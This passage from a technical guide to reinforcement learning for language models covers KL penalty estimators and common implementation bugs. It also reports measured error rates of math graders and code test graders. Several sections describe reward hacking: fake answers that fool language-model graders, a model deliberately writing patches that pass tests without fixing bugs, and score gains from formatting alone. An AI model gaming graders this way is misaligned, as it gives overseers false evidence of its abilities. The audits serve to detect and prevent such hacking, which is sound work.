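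Using K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model, which is worse than adding noise. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 50% each, and the policy gives A 10%. A correct penalty would raise A's probability. But K3 is 2.39 when the policy samples A and 0.14 when it samples B, so subtracting it from the reward lowers A's probability further. The penalty's gradient with respect to A's logit is +0.202 when it should be −0.198. If A's probability falls to 1%, the wrong gradient grows to +0.445. This feedback probably explains the collapses, which Shah and colleagues attribute more generally to bias and variance.

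Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss. The comparison used two mathematics tests, MATH500 and MATH², and three tests of college physics, chemistry and biology, with three seeds. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored an average of 6.21% higher in mathematics and 19.06% higher in science. Llama's gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in science. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%.

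Shah and colleagues emphasize the gains outside mathematics, but those were large only for Qwen. They also compared the placements at the same $\beta$, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better results throughout, so some of the gap may come from a penalty that was weaker in practice. Tang and Munos compared placements at equal distances from the reference model and found little difference, though they looked at training rewards and used a token-by-token penalty.

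A separate Qwen run supports the theory more directly, though it lasted only 150 steps. At $\beta = 0.1$, Shah and colleagues put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives both parts of the gradient. With its gradient corrected this way, K3 did better on every test than it did in the loss alone, and it had the best science results. K1 in the reward alone was best in mathematics.

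The penalty did not always help. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did best without one on CodeIO, a set of problems about predicting a program's inputs or outputs. Using K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance.

### Asynchronous runs

Large training systems often save time by sampling responses while another part of the program updates the policy. Because the responses then come from older versions of the policy, none of the four placements gives an exactly correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested such runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle. They used a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.005$ and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where the level is roughly the number of updates by which the sampler may lag.

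K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable at all three levels, while the other two placements were unstable. Training with no penalty was also unstable, which is the study's strongest evidence for using a KL penalty at all. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10 gave the same pattern, and K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on every final test. However, Shah and colleagues note that regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

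These results favor K1 in the reward as a default, but all of the study's experiments used either a leave-one-out baseline or Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, so a penalty in the reward can dominate groups in which every response fails, as the tiny prediction reward did in ALFWorld.

If four wrong responses earn 0 and their total K1 penalties before weighting are 1, 2, 3 and 4, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $\beta$. Programmers who move the penalty into the reward should turn off division by the standard deviation or apply it before adding the penalty.

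Shah and colleagues list the settings that select K1 in the reward:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left off |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

### Why K3 in the loss can still train stably

K3 in the loss has a biased gradient, but its average is the gradient of the forward KL, which still points toward the reference model. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the forward KL's gradient on a token's logit as the policy's probability minus the reference model's. In the two-token example, this is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.300$. This average gradient is zero only when the probabilities match, and its size never exceeds 1.

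When the policy and the reference model are close, the gradient from K3 in the loss is also nearly the right size. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.75 and the reference model gives it 0.8, K3 in the loss gives a gradient of −0.050, and the true gradient is −0.054. A strong penalty or a short run keeps the two models close on most tokens.

The two penalties differ more when the reward moves the policy far from the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model was evenly split between a right and a wrong answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the reverse KL gave the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. The best policy under the forward KL is $\pi(y) = \beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c - R(y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it gives the right answer only 95% of the time. A value of $\beta$ tuned for one placement may therefore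 be a poor choice for the other.

A single token can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient, even though the average gradient is bounded. K3 in the loss weights a token's gradient by $r$, apart from a term that averages to zero. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.1, $r$ is 100. Such samples are rare, but one can dominate a batch's gradient.

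This problem becomes much worse if the code computes one ratio for a whole response. A 5% difference per token compounds to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three estimators in the loss, with one ratio per response, for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Training was stable only with K2, which uses the logarithm of the ratio and has the right gradient. K3 was unstable, and with K1 the estimated divergence fell far below zero while the gradients grew out of control.

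### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found a missing factor in GRPO's penalty. GRPO samples from the old policy and may then make several updates on the same batch. To estimate the current policy's divergence from those samples, the code has to weight each term by the ratio of the current probability to the old one:

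$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(r - 1 - \log r)$$

The weight also corrects the gradient before the policy has changed. At that point the weight equals 1, so it doesn't change the penalty's value, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the product therefore gives both parts of the K3 gradient, which add up to $-0.300 - 0.047 = -0.347$ in the two-token example. If the code treats the weight as a constant instead of differentiating through it, the gradient is still $-0.300$.

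The corrected penalty also removes the large weights on rare tokens. After simplification, it weights each token's gradient by $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ times the ratio of current to old probability. For the token with a current probability of 0.001 and a reference probability of 0.1, the size of the weight falls from 100 to about 4.6 on the first update.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for one of DeepSeek's main models, uses the same corrected formula and says the original K3 penalty caused noisy updates that gradually degraded the model's responses. It doesn't compare training with and without the correction, so we can't tell how much this change helped. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, sometimes worked better in mathematics.

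Zhang and colleagues' full training method scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on the AIME. The method also changed the clipping and updated the reference model during training, so the KL weight may account for little of the gain. Because the corrected penalty works token by token, it still ignores each token's effect on later tokens.

The TRL bug that averaged a ratio over the whole sequence was in this correction. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, it affected only runs with `importance_sampling_level` set to `"sequence"`. The paper puts the reference model's probability in the weight's denominator, while DeepSeek's formula uses the old policy's. The two weights are equal only when the old policy is the reference model, so a programmer checking a fix should use DeepSeek's formula.

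### Plain errors

Code can either subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss. Switching between the two without changing the penalty's sign rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. With this mistake, the gradient in the two-token example becomes +0.347, and training makes A less likely.

Inverting the ratio can also flip the sign. It is easy to do because PPO's ratio has the current policy in the numerator, while $r$ has it in the denominator. *SeRL* (2025), a paper on training with little data, defines K1 in its appendix as $-\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the wrong sign for responses sampled from the policy. In the example it averages −0.223, and code that subtracted it from the reward would encourage drift from the reference policy. The error may be only in the printed formula.

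Inverting the ratio in K3 is harder to notice because the estimate is still never negative. With $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $r$, the estimate in the example averages 0.339 instead of 0.223. Passing the two models' log-probabilities to a library function in the wrong order has the same effect. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the result estimates neither KL divergence if the tokens didn't come from the model the function expects.

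K1's negative values have to stay. Some programmers replace them with zero, assuming they are errors because a divergence can't be negative. In the example, the two samples become 0 and 0.916, so the average doubles to 0.458. With K1 in the reward, the gradient shrinks by a third, to −0.229, because the penalty no longer rewards tokens that the policy produces less often than the reference model does. The logged penalty is therefore larger, but the pull toward the reference model is weaker. A programmer who wants a smoother curve can log K3 without training on it.

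If the code loads the wrong reference model, it can compute the KL penalty correctly and still pull the policy toward the wrong behavior. For example, the code might load the base model when training started from a fine-tuned one, so the penalty pulls the policy back toward behavior that fine-tuning had removed. Another mistake is to let the reference model share its weights with the policy. In Python, `ref_model = model` does this because it creates a second name for the same network, not a copy. The reference then changes with the policy, and the divergence stays at zero however far the policy moves. In a correct run that starts from the reference model, the divergence is almost exactly zero at first and then rises.

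Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off in the reference model. If it is on, the reference probabilities change every time the code computes them. With random errors of about 0.2 in the log-probabilities, K3 averages roughly 0.02 per token even if the policy and reference model have identical weights. Many current language models have no dropout, so failing to turn it off often has no effect until someone changes the model.

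Both sets of log-probabilities also need the same temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose the policy and the reference model both give A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, but the code uses a temperature of 0.5 for the policy only. The policy's probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the code computes a divergence of 0.081 between identical models. The penalty then trains the policy to become less certain, even though it already matches the reference model.

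Low precision matters most when the policy and reference model are nearly equal, because the penalty then depends on small differences between much larger log-probabilities. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, log-probabilities between −2 and −4 round to multiples of about 0.016, so smaller differences can vanish or jump to 0.016. Lambert's code avoids this by converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before computing log-probabilities.

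Amos shows that rounding can distort all three estimators even with 32-bit numbers if the models are close enough. He gives more accurate formulas but doesn't test their effect on training, and he acknowledges that early in a run the gradient from the reward may be much larger than these errors. The errors could matter more when all the advantages are zero, because the KL penalty is then the only source of gradients and the Adam optimizer can amplify very small ones.

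### Different probabilities from the sampler and the trainer

Most large systems sample responses with one program (the sampler), such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another (the trainer), such as FSDP or Megatron. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they use different low-level routines, add numbers in a different order and round differently. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that found such differences between vLLM and FSDP. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traced a sentence from one Qwen3-8B answer and found clear differences, and in some places even the most likely token differed.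 If the code takes the policy's probabilities from the sampler and the reference model's from the trainer, the KL penalty counts this mismatch as drift. The mismatch also moves PPO's ratio away from 1 before any update. Its numerical part stays roughly constant during training, but the part caused by sampling from older weights grows with the size of the updates. Remedies include more precise number formats, routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and weighting each token by a capped ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. For models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* found it crucial to make the trainer use the same subnetworks as the sampler. DeepSeek also excludes responses with negative advantages from the policy loss if their probabilities have changed too much since sampling.

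## Extracting and comparing answers in math training

A math grader checks a response's final answer against a reference answer. This is harder than it sounds, because models write the same answer in many forms. Most graders work in four steps:

1. Find the final answer in the response.
2. Normalize its text, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands.
3. Parse the text into a mathematical object, such as a fraction, a set or an equation.
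4. Test whether that object equals the reference.

A mistake at any step produces an ordinary-looking reward of 0 or 1.

### Finding the final answer

Training prompts often include an instruction to put the answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for formulas. Some graders instead search for a fixed phrase, read the text between two tags or take the last number in the response. A library may offer more than one rule. For example, NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* lists one check that searches for an answer pattern and a stricter one that requires a box.

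Each rule fails on some correct responses. If a response ends with "The area is 12, as all 3 methods confirm", a grader that takes the last number extracts 3. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, once accepted an answer only if it appeared in one exact sentence. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed questioned that model's low mathematics score, and the leaderboard's staff replied that correct answers in any other wording didn't count.

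Hugging Face later switched its Open LLM Leaderboard to its own open-source grader, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score on 1,324 hard problems rose by 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers and the old grader couldn't read boxed answers.

The extractor also needs a rule for responses with several boxes. Reading the last box works when a model boxes 5, notices a mistake and then boxes 7. But if a problem has two solutions, 1 and 3, and the model boxes them separately, the extractor returns only 3 and the grader rejects a correct response.

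According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* tries its most specific patterns first, starts with the last match for each pattern, and returns the first match it can parse. If the last box contains broken LaTeX, the program may therefore grade an earlier box that holds only an intermediate result.

### Normalizing and parsing

Normalization should remove only differences that don't affect whether an answer is correct. Math-Verify, for example, turns "10 cm" into 10. If the reference answer is 3 hours, a grader that drops the units from both answers wrongly rejects 180 minutes and accepts 3 minutes. Comparing the units as text would reject both, so the grader has to convert units to get both right.

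Parsing can lose part of an answer. The leaderboard's old grader used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and parsed the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ as just 0. If it parsed reference answers the same way, it would have accepted any equation with 0 on the right-hand side. Some notation is also ambiguous without the question. For example, (1,2) can be a point or an interval, and 3,14 can be two numbers or a decimal written with a comma.

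Math-Verify can also repair malformed LaTeX, such as `frac13` for 1/3. Hugging Face recommends turning these repairs off during training, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX to earn the reward. These strict settings reject some correct answers because of their formatting, so an evaluation that uses them will underestimate how many problems the model can solve.

### Testing for equality

A grader can compare two answers as text, as numbers within a tolerance, or symbolically, by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. The table shows which of these tests accept each of four pairs of answers.

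| Reference | Response | Text | Number | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1/3 | 0.333333 | No | Yes | No |
| $x(x+1)$ | $x^2 + x$ | No | Can't evaluate | Yes |
| $\pi/4$ | 45° | No | No | No |

The last pair fails every test unless the code converts degrees to radians. Many graders run the tests in sequence and accept the answer if any test passes. Adding a test can then turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so it reduces false negatives but may add false positives.

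The order of the two answers can matter too. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1,2) as a response when the reference is the inequality $1 < x < 2$, but by default it rejects the inequality as a response when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face chose this behavior so that a model asked to solve an inequality can't earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. A programmer who passes the two answers in the wrong order removes that protection and gets no error message.

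The comparison can also depend on which software is installed. According to the documentation of TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, its reward code for MATH compares answers differently depending on whether the user has installed Math-Verify, so the same script could give different rewards on two machines.

### Error rates of rule-based graders

A grader's precision is the share of the responses it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three open-source graders on samples from four mathematics training sets. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the reference answer, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

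On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three graders had a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics. Their recall was lower:

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

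The average covers only the four mathematics sets. The general science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, which also includes subjects such as finance. verl's grader has the lowest recall, probably because it mostly compares text while the other two parse LaTeX.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only strong models solve and which have more complicated answers. In one case, the grader rejected $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ when the reference was the equivalent $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 items from $n$. A grader that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

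The figure in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks much worse, with 38.5% of rejected responses that had a boxed answer later judged correct. The researchers generated four responses to each problem in a version of Big-Math with more than 250,000 problems and graded them with the rule-based Prime Verifier, which rejected 226,000 of those with a boxed answer. Two language models then compared the rejected responses with the reference answers, and both judged 87,000 to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

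The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not the false negative rate. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses. If most of the others were accepted and correct, the grader's recall was roughly 90%, close to what Huang and colleagues found. The abstract of *TinyV* describes over 38% of all model responses as false negatives, which overstates the share by a factor of about four.

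The most common cause was natural language in one of the answers, such as "odd" where the reference was "any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common. Some of the examples are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, and 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7, but a grader should reject the rounded values when the question asks for an exact answer.

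False negatives also tend to occur together. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. In GRPO, if the grader rejects every correct response in a group, all the responses get the same reward and the model learns nothing from their differences.

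### Errors certified by rewriting the reference

All these error rates depend on a person or a language model to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, published an audit in September 2026 that needs no such judge:

1. Take a reference answer, such as `\frac{1}{2}`.
2. Rewrite it without changing its meaning, for example by adding a period or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which affects only how the fraction looks.
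3. Compare the rewrite with the original using the grader. If the grader rejects it, that is a certain false negative.
4. Repeat with a change that does alter the meaning, such as adding 1. If the grader accepts the result, that is a certain false positive.

Xin applied 43 such changes, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. About 2,000 of the references were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the real datasets. Xin audited a text normalizer from the DeepSeekMath project, two configurations of Math-Verify, and a "cascade" that tries text, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn. The table gives the results for changes that preserve meaning.

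| Grader | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The cascade crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. Training code can detect a crash and leave the response out, but it can't distinguish a wrong rejection from a correct one.

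The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. Xin tested each kind of extraction separately and called LaTeX extraction the default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default uses both kinds together. Users who keep both on may get results that differ from both rows in the table.

Each rate in Xin's range of 53.8% to 95.2% covers only the categories that the grader is supposed to handle, although Xin describes the range as coming from identical inputs. The paper also lists rejection rates for the excluded categories. Including those categories lowers the rate to about 87% for the text normalizer and about 42% for Math-Verify with plain expressions, and leaves the other two rates unchanged. The excluded categories also account for about half of the disagreements between the two Math-Verify configurations.

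The range is still wide, but the text normalizer's lead isn't reliable. Without the synthetic references, it accepted 87.8% and the cascade 88.3%.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction and 74.1% with plain expressions. Both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a period followed it. Xin concludes that graders mostly need better text cleaning, not better parsing of difficult mathematics. However, half of the rewrites tested whitespace or punctuation, while only 2% tested sets. With LaTeX extraction, Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the set rewrites. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain these variations in the same proportions.

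### Off-by-one answers above 10,000

The audit also found a false positive in the cascade, which accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. It rejected all off-by-one answers for smaller references. The other three graders rejected all off-by-one answers.

A relative tolerance explains the threshold. The cascade accepts an answer $a$ to a reference $r$ if

$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

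For an off-by-one answer, the left side is 1, so the test passes whenever $|r|$ is at least 10,000. The formula predicts the observed threshold exactly, though Xin didn't rerun the audit with a different tolerance.

The overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers was 16.0%, the share of references that were 10,000 or more (206 of 1,287). Evaluating on AIME wouldn't reveal the error, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

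An absolute tolerance can be too loose when the reference answer is small. With a tolerance of 0.01, a grader accepts 0.005 for a reference of 0.001, although the answer is five times as large. It's safer to compare whole numbers exactly and use a tolerance only for decimals.

### Wrong reference answers

A perfect comparison still gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose seven of eight responses to a problem are correct and the eighth has the same wrong answer as the reference. Under GRPO, the wrong response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38.

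The error rates above don't include such cases. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues checked whether a response matched the reference, and Xin's method assumes that the reference is correct. Xu and colleagues came across three problems with wrong references but didn't measure how common these are.

Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a collection of labels for mathematical solutions. They also describe a study that deliberately built wrong labels from model answers that had been marked incorrect. But 16.4% of those labels were correct, because the original reference was incomplete (for example, it listed only one of two valid solutions) or the equivalence check had failed.

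If a strong model keeps giving the same answer and it differs from the reference, someone should check the problem by hand. Consistency alone doesn't prove the reference wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

### Using a language model as the grader

A language model used as a grader can match 45° to $\pi/4$ without a rule for it, but it also accepts wrong answers that rules would reject. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in which the rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

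False positives do the most damage when the policy is weak. If the policy answers 100 of 1,000 problems correctly, the language model, with those error rates, would accept about 84 correct responses and 302 wrong ones, so 78% of the rewards would go to wrong answers. The rules would accept about 90 correct responses and no wrong ones.

Many projects combine the two methods and use the language model only when the rules reject a response. This saves computing time and prevents the model from rejecting answers that the rules correctly accepted. It doesn't reduce the model's false positives, because the model still checks nearly every wrong answer.

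Huang and colleagues tested such a combination, using Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On Skywork-OR1, recall rose from 0.877 to 0.903, but precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954. Training took 25.7% longer than with rules alone. *TinyV* used a model of similar size that outputs only a verdict, without reasoning first, and training took only 6% longer.

Language models used as graders may also accept text that isn't an answer. Huang and colleagues submitted fake answers to 471 problems, such as a lone symbol, gibberish or an explanation in place of a result. The worst grader, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accepted 77.9% of the fake explanations. Larger models usually did better, but a 32-billion-parameter model accepted 16.6% of the explanations, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted none.

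The exception was xVerify, a model trained to output only a verdict. Its two versions accepted at most 1.1% of the fakes in the six main categories, possibly because they write no reasoning for a fake answer to influence. Grading ordinary answers accurately didn't guarantee that a model would reject fakes. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small reasoning model to grade better, its precision and recall both improved, but it accepted 35.0% of the fakes that used misleading opening phrases, up from 21.7%.

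### Training gains from misgraded baselines

Extraction errors in an evaluation can make a model seem to have learned mathematics when it has only learned to format its answers. Suppose a model solves 64% of the problems but boxes only three quarters of its correct answers. A grader that accepts only boxed answers scores it at 48%. If training teaches the model to box every answer, its score rises to 64% even though it solves no more problems.

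Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that this may have inflated several published results. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developers or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, even the trained model scored lower than those other sources had reported for the untrained one.

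One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. It reported that the model scored 49% on MATH-500 before training, but the same model scored 64.3% in a standardized evaluation. The table compares the reported gains with both starting scores.

| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
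| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8% | 13.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4% | 6.1 |
| Correct format | 16.4 | 65.4% | 1.1 |

Measured from the higher starting score, the gain from the format reward almost disappears, while nearly half of the gain from rewarding correct answers remains. An earlier account of the experiment, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reports gains of 19.8 points from rewarding the presence of a box and 24.6 from rewarding correct answers. In both accounts, the reported gain from the reward that ignored the answer was more than half the gain from the one that checked it.

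But the last column mixes two evaluations. A more lenient grader might also raise the scores after training, so the true gains could be larger than the column shows. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers instead of regrading the models, and they ask future papers to release model weights and individual responses. They also note that sampling temperature, length limits and example solutions in the prompt affect baseline scores, so the grader may not be the main cause of the gap.

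Formatting can't easily explain the gain from random rewards either. A random reward doesn't favor boxed answers on average, so something else in training or evaluation must have contributed.

Researchers can test for a formatting effect by saving responses from before and after training and grading both sets with the same lenient program. They should also report the share of responses from which the grader could not extract an answer. In the example with the 64% model, that share would fall from 25% to zero, while accuracy on responses with an extractable answer would stay at 64%.

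## Grading programs by running tests

For programming tasks, the grader runs the model's code and checks what it does. It usually works in five steps:

1. Extract the program from the response.
2. Run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory.
3. Apply the tests, for example by calling a function with chosen inputs.
4. Read the result from the output of the test software.
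5. Turn the result into a reward, usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

In tasks taken from real software projects, the response is a patch, a set of edits to existing files. The benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supplies hidden tests, two lists of test names, and each project as it was before the fix. Tests on the fail-to-pass list fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Tests on the pass-to-pass list check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

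### Faults in the surrounding code

A response may contain a first attempt, a corrected version and a usage example in separate code blocks. A grader that takes the first block grades the abandoned attempt, and one that takes the last block grades the example.

A grading script can drop part of a patch before running the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes two of the audit's own scripts that did this without raising an error. One dropped any new files that a patch created. The other applied the parts of a patch that fit, discarded the rest and ran the tests anyway, so the result was for a partly patched program.

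A timeout can mean that the program never finishes or that the machine is busy. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, reran unchanged programs on machines that were also doing other training work. The programs' speed rankings against a fixed set of human solutions shifted by 41.2 percentile points on average. On such machines, a tight time limit would fail some correct programs at random. Chambon and colleagues moved the tests to a separate cluster, and their grader doesn't count a timeout on a speed test as a wrong answer. A grader still needs a time limit, because one infinite loop can stall it.

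A grader should count a program crash as a failure, but if the sandbox crashes, it should record the reward as missing rather than 0. If the test software crashes before running any tests, it reports no failures, so a grader that only searches its output for the word "failed" gives the program a reward of 1. The grader should check that every expected test ran and passed. Running the reference solution through the same grader exposes many of these faults. Rajan excluded one of 50 sampled tasks because its reference patch failed.

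In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured the effect of fixing such faults one at a time, using 100 wrong programs for simple tasks such as reversing a string. The first grader ran only tests that the model could see, and it let programs print the expected answer instead of returning it. It accepted 55 of the wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the answer reduced the number to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Ray designed the programs to trigger these faults, so the numbers don't show how common the faults are in practice.

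### Why tests accept wrong programs

A grader without any of these faults can still accept a wrong program if the tests are weak. Suppose the task is to return the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order, and the model writes:

```
def common(a, b):
    return list(set(a) & set(b))
```

| Inputs | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
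| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The program never sorts anything. Python's standard interpreter stores a small set of whole numbers in eight slots, according to their remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore happen to come out in order, but 8 goes into the first slot. None of the first three answers contains an 8, so the program passes those tests. The example simplifies a ChatGPT program that *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed to be wrong with the fourth test.

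If a program gives wrong outputs for a share $f$ of possible inputs, it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-f)^n$. With $f = 5\%$, it has an 86% chance of passing three tests and a 0.5% chance of passing 105. But a program that fails on only one input in a thousand still passes 105 random tests 90% of the time, so testing unusual cases matters more than running many tests.

Tests check only a sample of a program's behavior, so they can accept wrong programs, but they usually accept a correct program however its author wrote it. Math graders tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers, because they compare the whole answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of the errors depends on what the grader checks and who built it. A math grader with a loose tolerance accepts wrong answers, and a test that checks for details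 of one particular solution rejects correct programs.

### How often tests accept wrong programs

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues made the first large measurement of how much having too few tests inflates pass rates. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs per task, and software generated many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the measured pass rate fell by up to 19.3% with one sampled program per task, and by up to 28.9% when the model had 100 tries per task and needed only one to pass. These reductions are relative, so GPT-4's drop from 88.4% to 76.2% counts as 13.8%.

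*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar comparison on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Each task has an average of 3.1 original tests and 105.4 extended tests. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, 15.30% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

The extended tests also have errors, so not all of those programs were wrong. Zhang examined a different pool of 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training and then failed the extended tests. Only 47.57% were wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, different conventions or time limits. The estimate was 68.84% at first and fell as the audit found more faults in the tests.

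Rajan measured how many tasks from real software projects accept a wrong patch when someone deliberately looks for one. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem, and Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix to check for differences in behavior. In the November 2026 version of the audit, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, accepted such a patch. So did two to four of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training set. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives higher figures, 28.5% and at least 25%, from the audit's first version. That version counted three SWE-bench Verified tasks as accepting a wrong patch when their only passing patches were the reference fix itself.

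The SWE-bench figure rose to 57.8% when a stronger model did the search, so the rate depends on the model doing the search as well as on the tests. Some of these patches may also be valid alternatives. In only 21.8% of the tasks, the stronger model's patches behaved differently on an input mentioned in the problem description.

Other audits examined patches that models wrote while trying to solve the task. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and regraded patches from the 30 best systems. The top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked patches by a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym, a training set built from GitHub projects. It counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a test run showed that the patch had broken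 existing behavior. Rajan also audited three public sets of solutions collected for training.

| Accepted patches | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 30 best systems (Yu and colleagues) | 19.78% |
| SWE-Gym, 9-billion-parameter model (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | 26.1% |
| SWE-smith training data (Rajan) | 6.9% |
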